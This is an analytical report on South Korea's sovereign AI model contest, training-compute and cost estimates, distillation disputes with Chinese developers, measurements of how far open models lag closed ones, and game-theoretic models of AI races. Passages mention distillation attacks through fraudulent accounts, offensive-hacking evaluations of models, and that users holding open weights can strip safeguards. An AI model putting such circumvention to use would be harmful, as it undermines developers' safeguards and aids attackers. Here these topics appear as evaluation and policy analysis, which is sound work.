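South Korea's science ministry launched its foundation model project in June 2025, five months after the release of R1. It aimed to produce a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry did not have enough processors to support many companies properly, so it organised a knockout contest. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry planned to drop one team every six months and concentrate its help on the rest.

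| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | The ministry picks five teams | LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| 15 January 2026 | It drops Naver Cloud and NC AI, and opens a place for a newcomer | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| Early 2026 | The start-up Motif Technologies joins | Four |
| 18 August 2026 | It drops Motif | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
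| February 2027 | It plans to choose the finalists | Two |

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, was an obvious favourite in the country's sovereign AI competition, but it lost its place over the rule that teams must train their models from scratch. According to Particle.news' *South Korea Advances LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in Sovereign AI Race*, the ministry objected that Naver's model relied on foreign components and on weights that others had trained. Auditors had examined the teams' technical reports and training logs.

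The ministry seems to have been stricter about borrowing weights than about borrowing designs. SK Telecom stayed in the contest even though its model, A.X K1, uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek invented and published in 2024. Borrowing weights lets a team skip some of the training, which borrowing a published design does not.

The rule does little to protect against foreign pressure, since no foreign company can recall weights that Naver has already downloaded. It makes more sense as a way to give Korean engineers practice. If Chinese and American companies stopped publishing their models, a country whose engineers had trained every part of a model themselves would find it easier to keep developing its own.

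The second elimination was more controversial. Officials gave up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user opinion. One of the benchmarks was Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from several difficult tests. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif had by far the best score of the Korean teams. The foreign scores come from Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

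| Model or team | Intelligence Index, August 2026 | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 63 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 | 61 | 97% |
| Motif | 47 | 75% |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% |

No Korean team was close to 95% by this measure, although scores are not strictly proportional to capability. The ministry then dropped the team that was closest.

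The points system helps to explain this, because the Intelligence Index was worth only 25 of the 100 points. If officials converted scores in proportion, Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points. User ratings, from 49 professionals and about 185 members of the public, differed by as much as 5 points between the first and last teams. Money Today concluded that these ratings decided the result. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said that no single category had decided it, and that Motif's model had done less well on usability and usefulness. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but the ministry did not change its decision.

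Rewarding usefulness is reasonable. SK Telecom had already supplied a version of A.X K1 for defence work, and Upstage had connected its model to popular websites and run it on Korean-made chips. But the ministry had promised both usefulness and progress to the frontier, and a contest that rewards usefulness will not necessarily pick the team most likely to reach the frontier.

The contest was cheap by the standards of the industry. Each of the three remaining teams received about 1,000 processors for the second half of 2026. An official estimated that renting these would cost about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (some $90 million) in all (Ahn (안) (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

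### How much compute went into A.X K1?

In December 2025, SK Telecom unveiled A.X K1, a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 10 trillion tokens (SK Telecom, 2025). It has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them, called active parameters, to process any one token.

A common rule of thumb gives the compute for such a training run. The computer needs about two operations per active parameter to process a token, a multiplication and an addition. It needs roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore six times the active parameters times the number of tokens:

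6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

The hardware records fit this result. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 processors for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million processor hours. Performing 2 × 10^24 operations in that time would require each processor to average 200 to 310 trillion a second, which is well within an H200's limits. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its older chips, the run would have cost $4 million to $5 million. SK Telecom obtained the processors itself, so the government paid for little of the computing behind one of its programme's best-known results.

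By the same rule, training the larger Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^24 operations. All 70 billion of its parameters are active, so it did not benefit from DeepSeek-style savings. It took three times as many operations as A.X K1, although it has less than a seventh of the parameters.

Frontier developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That upper limit is 50 times the estimated training compute of A.X K1.

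The true ratio could be much smaller, because 10^26 is an upper limit. A Claude model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would have needed only ten times as much compute as A.X K1. The Korean estimate also leaves out any training after the main run, such as practice on problems with checkable answers. Neither number includes failed runs or the experiments developers use to decide what to try. The same amount of compute also doesn't produce the same improvement for every developer. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, so 50 times as much compute would not by itself make A.X K1 as capable as a Claude model.

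### Can other countries afford the frontier?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that no state except the United States and China is credibly on the way to building independent frontier models. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

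Kaplan's figure makes the final run look more affordable than that. If SK Telecom had continued at the same pace until it reached 10^26 operations, it would have used 90 to 136 million processor hours, which would cost $180 million to $270 million at $2 an hour. South Korea, Japan or France could afford that. Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, which is a reason to doubt cost forecasts that rely on them.

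The final training run is only a small part of a frontier developer's costs, however. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to a half of development costs, and a government cannot easily hire researchers with frontier experience at any price. Researchers also need computing for their experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The conclusion that most countries cannot afford to develop frontier models therefore still holds, although the price of one training run is weak evidence for it.

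The cost of matching older frontier models is also falling. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. At that rate, a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023 would cost about $2 million three years later, even without cheaper chips. A determined government can therefore eventually afford to match an old frontier model, but the leaders will have a better one by then.

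#### South Korea tries again

In October 2026 South Korea set out plans for a separate frontier project, funded with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money and due to begin in March 2027. Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and 800 billion won would pay for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The state would take shares in the venture instead of giving grants. It also wanted private investors to contribute, and the figure under discussion in parliament was 11 trillion won.

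In an interview in Ahn (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu said that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic and that he was aiming for a model close to the best Chinese open ones. That is a more sensible target for 10,000 processors, but those models are improving too. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

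This project looks more like a response to Mythos than most do. Ryu said that the government and companies agreed that competition had entered a new phase since Mythos Preview appeared in April. Much of the money is also new. The ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027 was 9.4 trillion won, 84% more than in 2026, according to Seo (서) (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The increase of about 4.3 trillion won is slightly less than the frontier project's funding, so the ministry must have reduced some of its other AI spending.

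There are fewer records of how the decision was made. According to Seo (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, an opposition lawmaker said that the ministry had sent finance officials a draft budget on 29 May. That was seven weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview and two weeks before the American cut-off. If the draft included the frontier project, the cut-off cannot have caused the project. Finance officials have refused to publish the draft, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted that nobody had taken minutes at some of the planning meetings.

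The money is supposed to come from a new Future Fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). Parliament passed the budget on 2 December but cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to Cho (조) (2026), *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. The project may therefore get less than the government announced.

### The case for weaker models

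A country can gain something from a model that is well behind the frontier. Bae argues that each field needs AI suited to it in cost, speed, security and specialist knowledge, and that not all the AI used in industry has to be an enormous frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much of the work of defending computer networks, such as sorting through activity logs or deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the best model either. They recommend that smaller countries spend tens of millions of dollars, or at most a few hundred million, on computers that can run open or licensed models for the government and essential services.

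They also warn that such a model would not let a country match an attacker that has a better one. That matters more after Mythos, because finding unknown software flaws is one task at which frontier models are clearly ahead.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects Korean companies and public bodies to abandon the national foundation models as soon as the country has a frontier model, and he doubts that it is worth funding both. His argument also applies to foreign open models, which Koreans can already run on their own computers. A weaker national model therefore has to offer some other advantage, such as better Korean, training data from a known source or support from a local company.

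In a Facebook post at the end of September, Bae celebrated Stanford University's count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, the third-highest total in the world. He also acknowledged that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models. He said the project's next goal should be models that people choose to use.

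## How do developers behind the frontier catch up, and how far behind are they?

Many Korean workplaces use Chinese models, whose developers are themselves behind the American leaders, though only by months. Most estimates of their lag in 2026 fell between about two and eight months. The estimates vary partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on the US government's tests.

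### Why following costs less than leading

The first company to make an advance also pays for the ideas that failed along the way. Others can skip much of that search once they have seen the result. After OpenAI released o1, for example, rival laboratories knew that reasoning models were worth investing in, even without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most, made many of the field's main advances. Laboratories with less compute can keep up by replicating them. But a demonstration shows them only which direction to pursue, and they still need engineers who can find a working method, as well as enough computers to use it.

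Developers behind the frontier save work when others publish their methods. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 and published the memory-saving design that SK Telecom later used in A.X K1. The leading American companies disclose much less about their newest models, so rivals have to work out the method from the product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead, others identify and reverse-engineer the key advances, and the gap closes until the next jump.

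Open weights let a developer start from a finished model, and American companies do this too. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. It acknowledged building the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, only after outside developers spotted Kimi's name in the software. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an employee said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, which would leave Anysphere to supply the other three-quarters. Developers are also limited to models whose weights have been released, and these don't include the very best ones.

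Falling training costs help distant followers much more than close ones. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer three years behind needs less than a twentieth of what the leader used. A developer eight months behind needs half, and one that is three months behind needs 77%. The best Chinese companies are now so close that waiting for cheaper methods saves them fairly little. Frontier training runs also keep getting more expensive, as Woodward and Rogoyski show, so staying close to the leader costs more.

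### What distillation adds

In the original 2015 form of distillation, a student model learned to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to every possible answer. Today a developer usually sends the teacher many questions and trains the student on the finished answers, so the preferred term in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is "training on synthetic data."

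Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model can save a lot of time, because good worked answers are expensive to collect from people. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that relatively few such answers give a model an excellent start at reasoning, but that they are far from the main reason for Chinese progress.

Training on another model's answers doesn't transfer everything. Fudan University points out that the answers contain no information about how to design a model that is cheap to run. Developers also increasingly improve their models through trial and error on practice tasks, which the answers don't transfer either. There is less to copy if the original developer blocks requests about hacking or doesn't release the model at all.

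### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, including 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and about 150,000 by DeepSeek.

These totals are hard to interpret. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers use far fewer examples to teach an already trained model to reason or write software, so a few million good exchanges could matter a great deal.

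Anthropic also argued that people were wrong to take these companies' rapid progress as proof that chip export controls had failed, because much of that progress depended on American models. Anthropic has long supported the controls, so this conclusion suited it. OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to members of Congress that month.

The government took up the issue in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would create a public list of the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to help American companies identify and block it, and to look for ways to punish offenders.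 DeepSeek released V4 a day later, so its release did not prompt the memorandum. Fudan University notes that even before Anthropic's accusation, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had proposed a centre for sharing information, partly to counter distillation.

*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless and that its embassy in Washington objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. Fudan University gave a longer reply in May, accusing the Americans of double standards. It pointed out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had trained well-known models on the output of OpenAI's, that Anysphere had built on Kimi, and that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These examples do not show that the Chinese companies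 followed Anthropic's terms of service. They are a better objection to the word "theft", because courts have not clearly decided whether training on a competitor's output infringes the competitor's intellectual property.

On 8 September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory that names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the country's AI was the result of "high-level technological self-reliance", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

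Anthropic published larger figures the same month, including more than 151 million exchanges between May and July that it linked to Alibaba. But neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the strategy therefore goes beyond the published evidence.

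Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* expects that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of other models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to keep distilling from open models because the best ones are now so strong.

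In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. This may allow a better test of how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. If it is the core of their strategy, the models they train from now on should fall further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that same month, too early to show the effect.

### Chips at home and abroad

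A developer that spends little to learn from others still needs compute to run experiments, train models and serve customers. Chinese specialists told Graylin and colleagues in July that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. One specialist rated them below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei compensates by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. This makes large training runs possible but does much less to reduce the cost of each answer a model gives. Engineers also lose time adapting their models to Huawei's chips.

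As a result, Chinese companies still do most of their frontier training on foreign hardware. They mainly use chips in the class of Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, which they access through partners outside China. Critics of export controls say the controls were meant to prevent exactly this. Supporters reply that the lag in chips and the wasted engineering time are the intended effects, and that the controls are gaining time. Projections presented in Congress suggest that China will make its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping the chip.

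Graylin thinks the controls are a real burden, but that Chinese companies have adapted so thoroughly that tightening the controls further would achieve less. The offshore arrangement also makes those companies dependent on suppliers that Washington may be able to pressure. Distillation and published methods help followers waste less compute on bad ideas, but followers still need the chips.

### Measuring the gap in months

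A capability gap is the time between a leader's model and a follower's model reaching the same level. Raschka (2026) measured it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that makes models from different years comparable.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. The first publicly available closed model to score at least as high was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days (2.1 months) earlier, on 1 September. No open model had done better by 3 December, so the best open model was still at a level Anthropic had reached 93 days (3.1 months) earlier. By then, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

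The size of the gap depends on which date is used. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. Using the launch date gives a gap of 52 days, which is the better figure for a customer who uses the model online. Using the date the weights were published gives 64 days, which is better for a government that wants its own copy.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, used a method from school examinations. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates a level for every model and a difficulty for every task, and the difference between the two determines the chance of success. On its scale, this is roughly:

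chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − level) / 400))

DeepSeek V4 Pro reached a level of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 Pro would succeed half the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag in months by matching it to an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), looks only at hacking. It compares open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. It found that open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed to four to seven months.

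Two other estimates agree closely with each other. Epoch AI (2026) combined many tests into one index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks models can complete.

| Source and date | Model | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
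| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Zhipu | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Work by AI agents | 4.8, behind Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Work by AI agents | 6, behind GPT-5.2 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models in general | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
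| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open models | Broad index | 4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 3.1, when its weights came out |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1, when its weights came out |

### Why the answer changes with the test

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matches American models that are about two months old. In CAISI's evaluation, it came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three school and university mathematics competitions. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

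Developers can prepare for a public test by training on very similar tasks, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, but they can't easily do this for a test they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in showing an American lead, but it chose its tests before it knew the results. Its eight-month estimate is probably the better guide to how V4 Pro would handle unfamiliar work.

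Kimi K3 shows that the gap also depends on the field. When Moonshot launched it on 16 July, it ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The ranking came from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

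A week after the launch, the British and American testing institutes published much less favorable results for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each stage of an attack it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

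The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to see their full abilities, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. The test was also fairly small, but zero against 20 is too large a difference to put down to chance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if American companies' safeguards had kept the most useful hacking answers out of K3's training data, but no public evidence confirms that they did.

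Timing is another likely reason. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. The institute matched GLM-5.2 with models from November 2025 and February 2026, so its estimate of four to seven months cannot be used to predict how long open models will take to repeat the April jump.

Cloutier and colleagues find that open models are catching up faster after each such jump. Open models took about twice as long to match the model behind the first ChatGPT as they did to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which took 8.5 months. They matched Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the period of useful AI agents, in 4.8 months. The finding rests on only three cases, and the researchers chose the starting points afterwards. By Raschka's index, DeepSeek's R1 had already matched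 o1-preview after 130 days, or just over four months.

Test scores can also miss what users care about. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined tests. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will train models directly on users' feedback. This may give them a more lasting advantage, because a company that publishes weights for others to run sees much less of that feedback.

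### What unreleased models hide

All these comparisons count from the day the public could first use a model, but its developer may have had it for months by then. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after finishing its training. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it launched Fable 5.

This can change an estimate considerably. Raschka found that Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon released its weights on 1 December. If Anthropic had a model like Fable 5 in mid-February, Ergo came out 289 days after that, or nine and a half months. But this compares the end of Anthropic's training with Amazon's release date, so a fair comparison would subtract the unknown amount of time Amazon spent on testing and preparation.

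Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans have the best ones (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). There is no public evidence of a secret Chinese lead, and China's chip shortage makes one less likely. Public comparisons are a better guide to what customers can get than to what laboratories and their governments already have.

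Comparing open with closed models is also different from comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one by Raschka's measure.

### Why some Chinese models stay closed

Giving a model away attracts developers. According to Fudan University, they had made more than 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by April 2026, compared with 27,000 of Meta's Llama. But other companies can then sell access to the same model, often without having paid to train it.

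Moonshot has tried to get the benefits of both selling access and publishing weights. It first offered Kimi K3 through its own online service, at prices well below those of the leading American models, and then published the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot used a custom licence. DeepSeek, by contrast, is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and intends to keep publishing its weights, according to Graylin.

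Publishing a model's weights also limits what its developer can do about misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the July tests, and UK AISI says that users who have the weights can often remove safeguards easily. Moonshot therefore took material about cyberattacks out of the training data for K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Someone with suitable material could also train the missing knowledge back in.

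Beijing's draft export rules would still allow open releases under an automatic licence, so whether to release a model's weights remains mainly a commercial decision for now. Alibaba has become more selective about which models it releases openly. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said could rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Bloomberg reported that it was withholding the weights. Foreign governments that built national models on earlier versions of Qwen can't build on this one.

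## Do releases make competition between states more dangerous?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and researchers often worry most about close races. In mathematical models of technology races, a release can lead rivals to take more risks, especially if it makes them more hostile or helps one of them close the gap. Some releases could also make a race safer. After foreign releases, governments have spent more on AI and talked more about winning. There is much less evidence that any have neglected safety as a result.

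### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state takes steps to protect itself and another sees them as a threat and responds in kind. Both can end up less safe although neither meant to attack. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and attackers have the advantage. Claude Mythos makes defensive and offensive preparations hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender to repair can also find them for an attacker. Chinese officials reportedly feared that it would be used for attacks.

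*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the dilemma as a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a number that represents the strength of the rivalry. Suppose that number is 1. If both countries gain 10 units of capability, neither becomes more secure. If one pauses for safety work while the other gains 10 units, the country that paused loses 10 units of security. Each therefore keeps going, even if both would rather slow down. But the formula includes only relative power and leaves out accidents, so its assumptions already make racing look unavoidable.

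A threatened state may also try to slow its rival down. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect states to attack or disrupt what a competitor's AI depends on, such as data centres and electricity. Their diagram of causes and effects is a hypothesis that they have not yet turned into a working simulation.

### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

The standard model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), includes the risk of accidents. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster, so a winner with a safety level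 of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the other team can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. The follower compares two expected payoffs:

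- Overtaking is worth just under s − Δ, because that is the chance that its own AI works.
- Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success.

A rival does better by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader that chose a safety level above Δ/e would lose the race to a less careful rival. It has no reason to go below Δ/e, since it already wins at that level. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

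With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. The follower gains nothing by overtaking in the second case, because it would have to lower its safety level to just under 0.3, and it can expect a payoff of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) by staying behind.

### What a release changes

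A release can affect such a race by spreading knowledge, by changing how hostile the rivals are, and by revealing how far apart they are. The formula gives these risks of disaster for the first two effects:

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |

If a release helps the follower cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk doubles at the lower level of enmity. Publishing weights and methods spreads the most knowledge, and a restricted release spreads much less. The effect also depends on who publishes, since R1's training method was just as useful to the American leaders.

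Enmity depends partly on how leaders see the technology. Suppose a government values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −1. Losing is then halfway between disaster and victory, so enmity is 0.5. If the government comes to see a disaster as four times as bad, at −4, enmity falls to 0.2, and a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety. A frightening release could therefore raise or lower enmity. Mythos gave governments reason to fear American power, which could raise it, and AI-driven hacking by anyone, which could lower it.

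*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to argue that a state could pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, both states pause. If they fear it less and the two states are nearly level, both race. In intermediate cases, the leading state may pause while the trailing state tries to overtake it. The model shows that a pause can be rational, but it doesn't establish whether governments fear a catastrophe enough to choose one. The paper's evidence on that point is mainly expert statements and opinion polls, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

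#### Can more information raise the risk?

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that teams may take more risks when they know more. The paper's formulas give the following average risks for two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5.

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
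| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains less from cutting corners. But AI companies have a fair idea of what their own models can do, so what they learn from a release is mostly their rival's capability. In this example, that knowledge raises the risk slightly when enmity is high and lowers it slightly when enmity is moderate. Enmity itself has a far larger effect. Information matters more in some other cases. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

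These averages combine reassuring news with alarming news. A government can be careful if it learns that its rival is far behind, but not if it learns that the rival is close. R1 alarmed Washington because it showed that its rival was close.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so that a small lead only improves the odds. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only if small leads greatly improve the odds of winning. In their main example, public information makes the race safer when a lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning, and more dangerous when the chance is higher.

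Their historical cases support the theory only partly. They treat Sputnik as a public demonstration that the race was close, and say it surprised American policymakers. But CIA analysts had warned Eisenhower, and launching satellites carried little risk of a worldwide disaster. The missile race better shows what happens when rivals cannot check each other's claims. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet force. By 1961 the United States had built 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had built four.

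#### When the follower is the danger

In the simple model, a close race is the most dangerous case. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait until they understand a technology better, and finds that the danger depends on both how capable and how hostile the follower is. A follower that is far behind waits because it has little to gain from using a risky version early, and one that is only moderately hostile also waits. A very hostile follower that is fairly capable may gamble on an unsafe version, because that is its best chance of winning. Helping this follower catch up would reduce the risk, since it could then compete without gambling.

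The size of the gap between rivals matters for restrictions as well as for releases. Chip controls might make the race safer if they keep a hostile rival far behind, but more dangerous if they leave it only a little behind. Nobody can measure hostility or capability precisely enough to say which case applies to China.

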